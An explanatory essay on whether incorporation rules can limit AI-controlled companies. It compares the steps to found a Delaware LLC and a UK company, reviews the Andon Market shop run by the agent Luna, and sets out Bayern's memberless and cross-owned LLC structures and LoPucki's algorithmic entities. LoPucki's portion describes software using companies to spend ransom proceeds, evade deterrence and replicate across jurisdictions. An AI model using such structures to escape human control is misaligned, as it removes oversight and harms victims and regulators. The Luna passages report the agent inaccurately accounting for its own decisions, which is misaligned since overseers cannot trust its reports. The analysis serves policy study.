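# AI-controlled companies, and whether incorporation rules can limit how many are founded

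## How a company is founded and where a human is needed

A legal entity is an organization that the law treats as a person. It can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Companies are the most familiar kind, and most governments let almost anyone found one cheaply and quickly. For a long time this raised few questions about who would run the company, because a company could do nothing without people. AI systems can now order stock, set prices, write to suppliers and interview job applicants. Some legal scholars argue that existing law already lets software control a company with no human behind it. Others think company law could not contain such companies, and some want to create a separate legal form for them. If governments wanted to limit the number of AI-controlled companies, the rules on founding would be an obvious place to try, so it matters what founding involves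 and which steps require a human.

A company owns its own money and goods, so whoever controls it can direct a bank balance without being able to own one. This is the main attraction for software, which cannot legally own anything. The company can also contract with landlords, suppliers and employees, and it can sue and be sued. Its owners have limited liability: if they put in $10,000 and the company ends up owing $50,000, they lose the $10,000 and the creditors bear the rest, unless an owner gave a personal guarantee or acted unlawfully themselves. The company can outlive its founders, because ownership can pass to someone else while the contracts stay in force. Companies House, the UK registrar, also lists easier access to credit and greater credibility as benefits.

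### The steps, and who has to take them

In the United States, company law is mostly state law, and founders often choose Delaware. Nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). Small businesses usually take the form of a limited liability company (LLC), whose internal rules come mostly from a private contract called the operating agreement. The closest British equivalent is the private limited company.

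For Delaware, the charges come from the Division of Corporations' *Division of Corporations Fee Schedule* (2026), the yearly tax from ZenBusiness' *Delaware LLC Cost* (2026), and the ordinary waiting time from BizReport's *LLC Delaware Costs* (2026). For Britain, the charges are those Companies House has applied since February 2026, and the online processing time comes from Sleek, a firm that sells company formations.

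| Step | Delaware LLC | UK private company |
|---|---|---|
| Name | No charge if free; $75 to reserve it for 120 days | No charge; the registrar checks it on filing |
| Filing | $110, about ten business days; $50 extra for 24 hours, $100 for same day, $500 for two hours, $1,000 for one hour | £100 online, about 24 hours; £156 same day; £124 on paper |
| Agent or office | Free if the founder acts as agent; commercial agents commonly charge $50 to $300 a year | Free if the founder has a suitable address |
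| Owners and managers | Private agreement, no filing or fee | Part of the filing |
| Tax number | Free, usually at once online | Free, by post, usually within weeks |
| Bank account | Often free; days to weeks | Often free; days to weeks |
| Yearly upkeep | $300 tax | £50 confirmation statement, filed online |

Choosing a name requires only a search of the register. The Delaware filing, called the certificate of formation, is very short. It gives the company's name and its registered agent, the person or firm in the state that accepts lawsuits and official mail for the company. An "authorized person" signs it, and Delaware's LLC statute defines "person" to include companies and trusts as well as humans. The statute does not require the certificate to list any owner or manager, and the state does not check who is behind the company at this step.

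The registered agent can be a human resident of Delaware or a firm with an office there. Every LLC must give its agent the name and telephone number of a natural person (a human being) who will receive the agent's messages. This contact doesn't need any power over the company. The agent keeps the contact's details in its own files, and they don't appear on the public register.

The next step is the operating agreement, which settles who the members (the LLC's owners) are and who or what makes decisions for the company. Nobody files this agreement with the state. In Delaware, an LLC's members and managers may be legal entities, but a corporation's directors must all be natural persons. This is one reason the debate about AI control has centered on LLCs.

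The requirement for a human is stricter when a company applies for a tax number. The Internal Revenue Service issues the number free of charge, but the applicant must name a "responsible party", who has to be an individual and not another company. Under US anti-money-laundering rules, a bank that opens an account for a company must also identify and verify at least one human with significant responsibility for running it, as well as any human who owns a quarter or more. In Delaware, then, the stricter requirements for a human apply after the company exists. A company with no tax number and no bank account is still a legal entity, though it will struggle to do business by ordinary means.

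In Britain, a human is needed at the first step, registration. A founder submits one application naming the company, its registered office, shareholders, directors and the people with significant control. Shareholders may be other companies, but the Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person aged 16 or over. *Companies House doubles filing fee for incorporation* notes that new directors have had to prove their identity since November 2025. The tax authority then writes to the new company without being asked, and the bank separately checks the people behind it.

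In both countries, a founder who wants a working company must therefore produce a real person. But a nominee, who lends their name as owner or director while someone or something else makes the decisions, can satisfy the paperwork as well as a real manager can. A British director owes the company a duty to exercise independent judgment, but the registrar cannot test for that on the day of filing.

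### Three senses of AI control

People use "AI-controlled company" for at least three different situations, and much of the disagreement about such companies comes from running them together.

In the mildest form, human managers use AI as a tool. For example, a retailer's software proposes prices, and a manager accepts or changes them. This requires no new legal theory, and nearly every large firm already works this way to some degree.

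In another arrangement, humans own the company but an AI makes most of its business decisions. The owners can overrule or replace the AI, but may seldom do so. "AI-run company" is a convenient name for any company where AI makes most of the business decisions, whether or not a human could step in.

The most radical case is a company with no human controller, which the law professor Lynn LoPucki calls an algorithmic entity. It differs from an AI-run company with human owners in that no human has the legal power to dismiss the AI and take back the money. It need not be more automated, since the AI may place every order and answer every email in both kinds of company.

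The line between AI as a tool and AI as a decision-maker is much less clear, because it depends on how many decisions the humans make themselves and how many they approve without review. No standard company filing records this.

### Andon Market

Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 with an AI agent called Luna as its manager. Luna runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), the startup Andon Labs asked Luna to set up a shop and run it profitably, and provided a budget of $100,000, a company card and access to the internet. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff.

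Andon Market's homepage calls the shop "AI-owned" and attributes a motto to "Luna, Owner", but this ownership has no basis in law. Andon Labs signed the lease, which runs for three years at $7,500 a month according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The rent totals $270,000, well over twice the agent's whole budget, so the landlord is presumably relying on Andon Labs and not on the shop. Andon Labs also employs the workers, with guaranteed pay. Press accounts mention no separate company for the shop, which seems to be a project inside an existing one. The humans behind it are the co-founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, with a team of ten according to Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, an investor's listing.

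How much Luna decides is less clear. Petersson told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that the company's stores and cafés have no human decision-makers. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from thirteen days after opening, lists decisions that no human approved beforehand, including orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art consignment deals and changes to the staff schedule. But it referred broken tools and "strategic uncertainties" to "the Board", apparently people at Andon Labs. A language model's account of its own independence is also weak evidence. Luna explained to an NBC reporter why it had picked a certain brand of tea, although the shop sells no tea. Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’*, which recounts that episode, also reports that staff at Andon Labs approve significant purchases.

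The first dismissal is more informative because the order of events is on record. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and for months it only issued warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs eventually stepped in, had Luna look up its own rules and asked whether the worker still suited the job. Luna recommended dismissal only after this, and The Next Web reports that people at the lab checked the recommendation before acting on it. In its April post, Luna had claimed that it could "technically" fire people itself.

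*A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (EditorDavid, 2026) relays an SFGate reporter's harsher view that humans still rubber-stamp whatever Luna decides. It also quotes a clerk who told *IEEE Spectrum*, "It's almost like I'm running the store". By September, $60,000 of the budget remained.

On balance, Andon Market looks like a real case of an AI making the decisions in a human-owned business, but under supervision. The agent settles most routine questions. Andon Labs can overrule it on anything, holds every legal position that matters, and steps in when the stakes are higher. An algorithmic entity would have nobody to do these things.

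### The founding rate

One shop, Andon Market, is little evidence of how many such companies will be founded, which is what limits on founding would restrict. The founding rate is the number of companies created per unit of time. The stock of companies, such as Delaware's 2.3 million, is the number that exist, and it grows only when foundings outpace closures. Several firms now want to make businesses like Andon Market easy to copy. In September 2026 Andon Labs offered outsiders a waitlist for Pion, the platform on which it runs its own businesses, which includes email, phone and banking. A month earlier Naïve, a startup in Palo Alto, had announced $28.5 million of investment for tools that let AI agents run entire businesses.

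Organizational ecology, a branch of sociology that studies populations of organizations much as biologists study populations of animals, suggests how the number of AI-run companies might grow. In the 1980s, Michael Hannan and John Freeman found that foundings of American labor unions first rose and then fell as the number of existing unions, the density, increased. Hannan and Glenn Carroll later reported the same pattern for breweries, newspapers and banks. A common version of the model sets the founding rate at density N to exp(a + bN − cN²), with b and c positive, so the rate rises until N reaches b/(2c) and then falls. The proposed reason is that early organizations make a new form familiar and respectable, which helps the next founder, while later ones mostly compete for the same customers, staff and money. Critics reply that the number of organizations is a crude measure of respectability.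 If the pattern applies to AI-run companies, they are probably still on the rising side, where each one makes the next easier to found and an early limit would have the most effect. But these studies covered organizations that humans founded and staffed, and competition may not reduce foundings until much later when a founder's main expense is computing.

Incorporation rules could limit how many AI-controlled companies are founded because the other costs of starting one may be low. Someone opening an ordinary shop needs rent, stock and months of work, so a $110 filing fee does not affect the decision. For a founder whose AI agents can start and run a thousand small online businesses, the agents' work may cost little per business. The filing fee, the yearly tax and the time of any legally required human then become a large share of the cost of each additional company. At Delaware's current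 prices, a thousand LLCs cost $110,000 to form and $300,000 a year to keep. Requiring ten minutes of one person's attention for each would add about 167 hours of work. Raising the filing fee tenfold would add $990 to the shopkeeper's one-time costs and $990,000 to the cost of forming the thousand LLCs.

There are also few registrars, and no one can obtain an LLC or a British limited company without going through one. However, registrars control the supply of companies, not the use of AI inside them. As far as anyone has reported, Luna's shop did not need a new company.

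## The view that existing law already lets software control a company

Andon Labs can dismiss Luna and keep the money, so Andon Market is not an algorithmic entity. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already lets a founder set up a company in which nobody has that power. His argument relies on the LLC and does not require a new statute or a ruling that software is a person.

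The argument starts with ordinary contract law, which lets people bind themselves to the result of a calculation that none of them could follow. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, points out that business owners may agree to share profits by a formula that only a program works out, and the result is still enforceable. An operating agreement is also a contract, so it can commit the company to act on a program's output. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, calls agreements "isomorphic with algorithms", meaning that an agreement can attach legal consequences to any state a program may be in, provided someone can prove that state to a court. The program doesn't have to be intelligent. Bayern's examples include a broker of cloud storage, an escrow agent (which holds money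 until both sides of a deal have performed) and a network of vending machines that pays people to refill it.

This alone does not make the software independent, because members can amend the operating agreement and take back their power. Bayern's technique therefore removes the members.

### Four steps to an LLC with no members

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the procedure. A human founder forms an LLC in the usual way and becomes its only member. The founder then has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it will act as the software determines. Next, the founder transfers to the LLC any equipment the software runs on and any intellectual property that covers it, so that no outsider owns what the software needs to run. Finally, the founder gives up membership, or "dissociates". The LLC then has no members, and its operating agreement gives legal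 effect to the software's decisions.

Three of these steps raise few problems. Single-member LLCs are common, and an LLC can own computers and copyrights. One scholar's work suggests that an agreement to do whatever a program determines might be too vague to enforce. Bayern answers that courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that the drafter can always be more specific. The serious dispute is over the founder's departure.

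Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, suggests that some people would give a business away like this for the technical challenge, and others because they want a service that charges only what it costs to run. Bayern, Burri and colleagues, in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, imagine a rich founder who wants to preserve a digital archive forever and trusts software more than future trustees to do it. These motives are believable but unusual, and a founder who wants the profits has good reason to remain a member.

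### A thin kind of legal person

Bayern claims only what he calls a thin conception of legal personhood, in which a legal person is anything to which the law can ascribe a right, a duty or a power. The basic legal abilities that matter in practice are making contracts, owning property, suing, defending lawsuits, and acting as an agent or appointing one. His argument does not cover constitutional rights such as free speech, and he takes no position on whether software has moral standing.

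The legal person is the LLC, not the software, but this makes little practical difference because only the software makes decisions for the LLC. A robot that controls an LLC could buy a house in the LLC's name, even though Bayern supposes that a hundred lawyers would probably all say a robot cannot buy real estate.

Bayern's list of basic legal functions also includes entering a general partnership and holding shares in a corporation, so a legal person made in this way can help make others. Since Delaware lets a company form and own an LLC, a memberless LLC there could form subsidiaries, each with its parent as a member, and these could form more. Each company would still need a human contact for its registered agent, but the founder would have to withdraw only once. This power to form more companies matters more for the founding rate than the first memberless LLC does.

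Such a company would remain subject to outside law. Customers could sue it, regulators could fine it, and the state could dissolve it as it can any LLC. If it ignored a lawsuit, the court could enter judgment for the other side. Bayern proposes keeping a lawyer on retainer from the start, with power only to defend the company in court. In 2014 he thought AI was probably not yet good enough to respond properly to a lawsuit. That obstacle looks smaller now that Luna has recruited a shop's staff, though Luna lost track of its own attendance policy for months.

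### If the law insists on members

Bayern has two fallback structures in case courts refuse to accept an LLC without members. One is cross-ownership, in which the founder forms two LLCs, A and B, and gives each an operating agreement that defers to software. A then admits B as a member, B admits A, and the founder leaves both. Each company now has one member, which is a legal person, and no human belongs to either. PBS's *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person* describes a version in which a different AI system runs each company.

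Corporate law has long dealt with a similar trick, in which directors use cross-held shares to keep themselves in office. Delaware's corporation statute denies a vote to a corporation's shares when they are held by the corporation itself or by another corporation it controls. A typical LLC statute has no such rule. Even if it did, neither LLC would need to vote, because the operating agreements already leave the decisions to software.

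Bayern describes only a pair of LLCs, but the same reasoning applies to longer loops. Ten LLCs could form a ring in which each is the sole member of the next. At Delaware's prices, the ring would cost $1,100 to form and $3,000 a year to maintain. An investigator who traced the ownership would return to the first company without finding a human. Any company in the ring could also own a chain of subsidiaries. Bayern notes that two cross-owned LLCs may come from different states, which could make it harder to gather evidence and to establish which court has jurisdiction. Longer chains could involve more states.

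The other fallback keeps human members but makes it practically impossible for them to override the software. Bayern calls the obstacles "vetogates", a political science term for the points at which opponents can stop a bill. In his most extreme example, an LLC has 1,000 members who barely know one another and have each accepted a small payment to join. For any new business decision or change to the operating agreement, 990 of them must agree. Eleven refusals block a proposal, and 20 members have accepted a further payment to vote no every time.

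He also offers a more realistic version, in which four people who support the project remain members. The operating agreement requires all four to consent before anyone interferes with the software, and they sign private contracts not to interfere or ask a court to dissolve the company. Supermajority rules and deadlock among members are both common in small firms. Courts can dissolve a deadlocked LLC when a member asks, but they seldom do.

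The two fallbacks differ in how much control they leave to humans. Four members who must act together still control their company, though they have made that control difficult to use. Their company is closer to an ordinary AI-run company than to an algorithmic entity. The 1,000-member version comes much closer to an algorithmic entity, but the arrangement is rather conspicuous. Cross-ownership leaves no human with any power, and it also meets a literal requirement that every LLC have a member. If Bayern is wrong about memberless LLCs, cross-ownership is probably his strongest alternative.

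### Scherer's objection and the ninety-day rule

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), Matthew Scherer argues that the law would not let the company outlast its last member. New York's statute defines an LLC as an unincorporated organization of one or more persons, so Scherer concludes, in words that Bayern quotes, that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless." He adds that LLC statutes assign management to members or managers, and so assume that some exist. More broadly, he argues that a court would find it absurd for rules meant to help people do business to produce a company without people, and would refuse to read them that way.

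The best test of this view is the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute on which more than twenty states have based their LLC laws. Under the act, the events that dissolve an LLC and require it to wind up its affairs include "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members".

Scherer's point about definitions is hard to reconcile with this wording. The uniform act lets an LLC exist for ninety days without members, which would be impossible if it stopped being an LLC as soon as its last member left. The question is therefore whether an operating agreement can extend that period indefinitely.

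There are good textual reasons to think so. The uniform act lists provisions that an operating agreement cannot change, and the list includes dissolution by court order but not the ninety-day rule. Bayern acknowledged in 2014 that the omission might be an oversight, but the drafters' official comment to the 2013 version makes that unlikely. It describes the dissolution section as default rules, which apply only if the parties don't choose otherwise, except for the parts on dissolution by courts and state officials. Arizona's version goes further. According to *Operating Agreement; Scope, Function, and Limitations*, the law firm KEYTLaw's copy of the provision, the operating agreement prevails whenever it conflicts with the statute, apart from listed exceptions.

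The purpose of the ninety days gives Scherer more support. Utah Code's *Events causing dissolution* (2024) lets a memberless LLC avoid dissolution if the people entitled to most of its payouts agree to admit a new member and someone joins. Florida Statutes' *Events causing dissolution* (2023) contains a similar exception. California's rule, in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), allows a dead sole member's heirs to take over the membership. Under Casemine's *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 7-80-801*, a memberless Colorado LLC dissolves on the ninety-first day unless someone has joined by then. All four states seem to treat the gap as time to find a successor, so a founder who extends it indefinitely with no successor in mind is using the rule for a different purpose.

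Another problem is that the uniform act defines an operating agreement as an agreement "of all the members", including a sole member, as KEYTLaw shows in a comparison with Arizona's law. Once the last member has left, a court could ask whose agreement it is. Bayern could reply that the founder was a member when the LLC adopted it and that the founder's departure does not cancel it. That answer seems reasonable but not obvious, and the whole technique depends on the agreement surviving.

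In New York, an LLC can go without members for 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides, so the statute expressly lets the parties change the limit. But a judge could hold that a "period" must end, and that an LLC therefore can't go without members indefinitely. Virginia law may suit Bayern's argument best, because he reports that it lets an LLC begin without members and sets no default time limit for replacing the last one.

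Bayern has the better argument on the wording alone in states that follow the uniform act, mainly because of the drafters' comment. The apparent purpose of the ninety-day period favors Scherer, and a judge who disliked the result would have enough grounds to reject it.

### Bayern's reply

Bayern answers the textual points in a 2019 essay. The body that wrote the uniform act has told its drafters since 1953 not to put substantive rules into definitions. New York's definition of an LLC applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and the same statute provides for LLCs without members. Bayern also disputes that members or managers must run the company. The uniform act defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so an LLC with no members and no managers fits the definition. Scherer had also suggested that LLC managers in New York must be human because the statute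 refers to a manager as "him or her", but Bayern points out that companies have managed other companies there for decades.

Bayern then argues that memberless companies are already familiar to lawyers. Some firms keep "shelf LLCs", formed in advance and held until a client needs one. NCCUSL's *Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2006), the drafters' edition with comments, lists the ability to "pre-file" a certificate before there is a member among the act's noteworthy provisions. This shows that the drafters had thought about LLCs without members. It is weaker evidence about permanently memberless LLCs, since a shelf company sits idle and "pre-file" implies that a member will follow. He accepts this difference but thinks most of Scherer's technical objections would rule out both kinds.

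Another reply is that dissolution doesn't end a company at once. A dissolved LLC still has to collect what it is owed, sell its property and deal with lawsuits. This can take years, and people who are not members can manage it. So software could control even a dissolved LLC, at least to close it down. Bayern and colleagues consider whether an autonomous system could use the rules for this final phase to operate indefinitely, but they acknowledge that this would prolong a phase lawmakers meant to be temporary. It is also unclear how far a company in that phase could make the new contracts a growing business needs.

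Bayern also gives a more practical answer to the charge of absurdity, asking how the question would ever reach a court. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors discover who controls the owner. It would be unjust for a judge to give the house back to the seller, who has already been paid, or to let the state seize it. The neighbors have suffered no legal wrong, so it is hard to see what they could sue for. If the company were an online service, it might have completed millions of transactions before anyone discovered who controlled it.

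This argument is more persuasive about past transactions than about the future. A court could let the sale stand and still order the company to wind up, which would end the software's control of it. The LLC would sell the house and pay its creditors, and the judge would have to find an owner for whatever remained. That would be awkward because the company has no members, but courts could find an answer.

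In a shorter article from 2019, Bayern also doubts that courts could draw a workable line. Everyone accepts the single-member LLC, so if the law banned only memberless ones, one cooperative human could satisfy the ban by joining and leaving everything to the software. He asks whether an LLC with no members differs from one with thousands of powerless members. In practice it may not. But in his longer essay from that year, Bayern warns that a founder who stays on as sole member could rewrite the operating agreement and take the company's gains. Keeping one human member therefore does make a difference, unless the agreement also restricts what that person can do.

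Bayern's reply about jurisdiction may matter most. A founder can choose where to form an LLC, and under the internal affairs doctrine other states generally apply the law of that place to the LLC's internal governance. Scherer's objection therefore has to hold under every state's statute, because founders could use the technique if even one state's courts accepted it. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts Bayern's demonstration and finds it alarming.

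### Corporations and other countries

The argument does not extend to corporations. Rhee (2025), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, reads current American law as requiring the managers of corporations to be natural persons, while allowing legal persons to manage other kinds of firm, such as LLCs and partnerships. A corporation would therefore still need human directors, though they might approve everything an AI proposes.

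Robert Rhee's reading also shows why Bayern takes an indirect route. Software is not a legal person, so permission for legal persons to manage an LLC doesn't by itself let anyone appoint software as the manager. Rhee discusses a future in which the law grants personhood to sufficiently advanced AI, but even then he would let it manage only private, noncorporate firms, because corporations affect society more when things go wrong. Bayern's structures don't depend on such a law, because the software holds no office in them. The operating agreement adopts the software's decisions as the company's own, and where the law requires a legal person as member or manager, another LLC can fill the position.

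The law outside the United States leaves less room for software to control a company. Bayern and colleagues examined three European countries. Britain requires a company to have a human director, so software cannot fully control one. The British limited liability partnership is more promising, since it has no board and its two required members may both be companies. If both members left at the same time, no rule would automatically close the partnership. But a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and the registrar could eventually strike it off for failing to file accounts, which members have to sign. Bayern and colleagues expect a partnership that keeps two corporate members to last longer. If those members are British companies, each needs a human director.

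German lawyers have argued about companies without members since 1915. One can arise by accident, for example when a company inherits its own shares from its only owner. Most now think that such a company may exist only temporarily before it dissolves. One of their main objections is that such a company has no body that can make decisions, but software might serve as one. However, German law requires managing directors to be human, and Swiss law requires the same of the supreme governing body of every private entity. Full control by software is therefore possible mainly in America, and there mainly for LLCs.

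### What a test case would have to decide

Neither Bayern nor his critics report a court ruling on a memberless LLC controlled by software, or name a real company of this kind. In 2019 Bayern described such structures as still to be seen in practice. He and his colleagues knew of no litigation over the British variants. PBS's account depends on courts upholding the maneuver.

The lack of known examples is only weak evidence that none exist. A Delaware certificate doesn't have to name any members, so a memberless LLC would look like any other on the register. Handling money is a more serious obstacle, because the tax authority and the bank both require a human. If a founder met those requirements and then left, the records would still name someone who no longer had a role in the company. In 2014, Bayern proposed using Bitcoin, which lets software receive and spend money without a bank. This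 would work best for a business whose suppliers and customers also use cryptocurrency, such as one selling online storage.

A dispute would most likely begin with someone who had lost money, such as an unpaid creditor or an heir who thought the founder should have left the business to the family. State officials might also sue to dissolve the company. The court would first decide whether the person suing had the right to challenge the company's internal arrangements. The central question would then be whether an operating agreement can postpone dissolution indefinitely and remain in force after the last member has gone. If so, Bayern's technique works in that state. Otherwise, the LLC dissolved when the statutory period ran out, perhaps years earlier, and the judge must decide which later contracts stand, who will wind up the company and who gets any surplus.

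If two LLCs are each other's only member, none of this would settle whether either has a member in the sense the legislature intended. LLC statutes routinely let one company own another, so a court that rejected the arrangement would have to explain why the law allows long chains of ownership but not circular ones.

In some states the judge would also have to consider newer laws. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article published by the California Law Review, discusses statutes against AI personhood in Idaho and Utah. The company's lawyers would presumably reply that their client is an LLC and that nobody is asking the court to recognize software as a person. The judge would then have to decide whether a ban on AI personhood also covers a company that AI controls. Utah has also enacted the ninety-day rule, so a court there might have to answer both questions in the same case.

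## The view that AI-controlled companies are a danger company law cannot contain

Bayern saw few drawbacks in letting software control a company, and he wanted people to experiment before legislatures wrote rules. He reasoned that software gains little from having a company to itself, because a single willing human can already let it run an ordinary one. In 2018 LoPucki reached the opposite conclusion about the same legal technique, arguing that algorithmic entities would make AI much more dangerous, that they would be most successful at crime, and that company law cannot stop them.

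Under LoPucki's strict definition, software controls a company only if it makes the decisions without human participation and its creator can no longer modify it. He doubts that an LLC can go without members, and he relies on Bayern's other structure, in which two LLCs own each other. Scherer's objection to memberless companies therefore does little to weaken LoPucki's argument.

### An identity to trade behind

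LoPucki begins with what a program gains from having a company. He imagines a program that encrypts people's data and demands a ransom in Bitcoin. It can commit the crime and collect the money without a legal identity, but it has trouble spending the proceeds. It cannot lease an office, open a bank account or sue a supplier. A fake human identity would be a poor solution, because creating one is a crime, someone may expose it at any time, and business partners eventually expect to meet the person. A company would give the program a lawful identity, and different employees could represent it without seeming odd. A program could also have as many companies as it could pay for.

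Someone still has to launch the first AI-controlled company and give up control of it. LoPucki suggests several motives, including terrorism, a wish to benefit some person or cause, curiosity, and a wish to keep influencing the living after death. He points out that people have spent a lot of time and money on computer viruses that earned them nothing. The most legally interesting motive is avoiding liability. If a founder tells the software to maximize returns and then gives up control, prosecutors may be unable to prove that the founder intended its later crimes, though they might still prove recklessness.

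Cost was a bigger obstacle when he wrote. He thought a complex business might need something like IBM's Watson, on a supercomputer costing $500,000 to $1 million. Luna, which runs a shop, is built on a model that any business can rent.

### Why crime would suit it

LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to prosper first in crime and terrorism. The police cannot imprison an algorithmic entity, which gives it an advantage in crime that no human rival can match. In honest business, it may have only a modest cost advantage over companies run by people. LoPucki argues for this prediction but gives no actual cases.

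He also argues that software without a human partner would be more ruthless, because even the most callous person stops somewhere, while a program may understand the harm it does and be indifferent to it. This is the weakest part of his argument, because it depends on how developers have trained the software. Commercial developers now train their models to refuse to help with serious crimes, though the training sometimes fails. Luna, for example, was not ruthless with its employee who was late, but patient for a long time.

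LoPucki's point about deterrence is stronger. A government can threaten the manager of a criminal company with prison, and friends and relatives can shame a manager whose conduct is legal but abhorrent. Neither works on software. A program might avoid a method it predicted would fail, but LoPucki thinks no threat would make it give up its goal.

Ease of copying has the greatest effect on the number of companies. An owner who wants to duplicate a human-run company must either recruit another manager, which is slow and risky, or have the same person run both, which gives a court grounds to treat the two as one. A copy of the software can run a second company as soon as that company exists. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that are each 90 percent likely to ban algorithmic entities. If a program controlled a company in each, one would survive on average. If the ten decisions are independent,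 the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, and with fifty jurisdictions it is over 99 percent.

Real legislatures do not decide independently, and a serious scandal could produce bans in many places at once. A judge might also extend the reasoning about a shared manager to a thousand companies running the same program, but that would require one court to have jurisdiction over all of them, or many courts to cooperate.

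### How many kinds of company would do

Rhee reads American law as requiring human managers for corporations, which would confine the problem to LLCs and partnerships. LoPucki disagrees, noting that Delaware's corporation statute requires a board of directors "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the company's certificate. To test this exception, he formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate gives it no board and makes BA 230 LLC its manager. Delaware issued the charter and later accepted an annual report that named no director. In August 2017, the state's website still listed the company as in good standing.

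The experiment shows what a filing office will accept, and no judge has ruled on BA 230. But the office's acceptance may be all a founder needs for years. LoPucki finds similar openings in the model corporation statute that more than half the states have adopted, and in the uniform partnership acts. Companies listed on a stock exchange are harder for software to control, because investors expect reputable human directors and anyone who controls more than 5 percent of the shares must disclose it. He concludes that software would have to commit securities fraud to control a listed company without revealing that it is software.

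He then surveyed eight jurisdictions outside the United States, chosen to differ in geography and in how actively they sell company charters to foreigners. He examined the most common kinds of company in each and reported the kind most open to control by software. The table follows his order, from most to least receptive. All eight require at least one member or shareholder from the start, but that member or shareholder may be another company.

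| Jurisdiction and form | Circular ownership | Who receives the owners' names | Humans required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | Not prohibited | Nobody | None |
| Ras Al Khaimah (UAE) offshore company | Weakly prohibited | The public | None |
| UK company | Prohibited | The public | One director |
| Chinese LLC | Not prohibited | The government, for founders | One director and one supervisor |
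| German GmbH | Not prohibited | The public | One director |
| Japanese LLC | Not prohibited | The government | One representative |
| Indian limited liability partnership | Not prohibited | The government | Two designated partners |
| Swiss LLC | Prohibited | The public | One managing director |

These results are more modest than the claim in his article's opening summary that algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of a large majority of entity forms in most countries. The survey covers one form per jurisdiction, and only two of the eight require no human at all. The results better support his later claim that software could control at least one type of entity in most jurisdictions, sometimes through nominees.

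Even that depends on how much control a human nominee has. Bayern and colleagues read British, German and Swiss law as ruling out full control by software, because a human must hold office. LoPucki reads much the same statutes as requiring only a clerical role. He argues that outside Switzerland and China the required human need not exercise any judgment, and that outside China the owner can dismiss the human at will. Directors owe a legal duty to the company, but he cites plenty of evidence that nominees do what their appointer wants.

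The busiest nominees he mentions each held more than 4,000 directorships. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year can give each of 4,000 companies half an hour. Requiring every company to have a human director therefore does little to limit how quickly companies are founded, unless the rule also limits how many companies one person may direct.

### LoPucki's verdict on repair

The rest of his case is about enforcement. A company can change where it is registered without moving its staff or goods, and six of the eight jurisdictions let companies transfer their registration both in and out. The software can be anywhere. Governments mostly do not know which humans ultimately own or control the companies they charter (their beneficial owners), so they could not identify the companies that have none.

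Governments also earn money from founders, so states and countries compete to attract incorporations by offering rules that founders like. This rivalry is called charter competition. In the mid-2000s, company fees and taxes supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue. Bayern had noted that legislatures could easily amend their LLC statutes if they disliked memberless companies. LoPucki replies that a legislature with this much revenue at risk will hesitate, and that if it does act, most of the affected founders will form their companies under another government's law.

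He lists four changes that would be needed:

- direct regulation of advanced AI, with required programming features and checks that developers have installed them
- a ban on algorithmic control of legal entities
- disclosure of every entity's beneficial owners
- automated cooperation between countries, so that investigators could trace money in real time

Company law covers only the second and third of these, so even perfect incorporation rules would not satisfy him. He calls the changes "difficult or impossible to make in time to prevent catastrophe". He thinks governments will probably never act if they don't do so before algorithmic entities become rich, partly because those entities could spend money to oppose reform.

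A bill to make American companies report their beneficial owners had been before Congress in various forms for nearly a decade when he cited an estimate that it had a 1 percent chance of passing. Congress passed a version in 2021, but four years later the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which removed most of its effect. He underestimated the bill's chances, but the exemption is consistent with his claim that disclosure faces powerful opposition.

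Recent events support him on charter competition too. Quinn reports that Delaware is considering a law that would let AI agents manage companies as a test. Argentina's president proposed a category of non-human corporation in June 2026. But Congress could override state company law, and TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) describes a letter of October 26 in which James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the proposal. Congress has seldom wanted to override state company law, though, and Comer's letter is only a request for documents.

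### Machine corporations

The newest version of the argument comes from *The Rights Monster* (2026), by Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist at Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Much of the paper concerns whether AI systems deserve the kind of personhood that humans have, and Hoel and Aguirre say that current systems do not. They also consider the practical kind that companies have, and call companies run by AI "machine corporations". Their term is looser than LoPucki's. One of their examples is Delaware's proposal, which they describe as a company with a single member and an AI agent in full charge. Such a company may still have a human owner.

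People who hold this view worry first about the rights that come with a company. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, calls the company form a "massive shortcut" because companies have gained many person-like rights over several centuries, and an AI that runs one can use them all. LoPucki's list includes privacy, legal representation, equal protection and freedom from unreasonable searches. Two of the most contested rights are recent. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), the Supreme Court affirmed in 2010 that freedom of speech applies to corporations, and held in 2014 that privately held corporations have a right to the free exercise of religion. Hoel expects AI-run companies to be able to spend money on elections because of the 2010 case, *Citizens United*.

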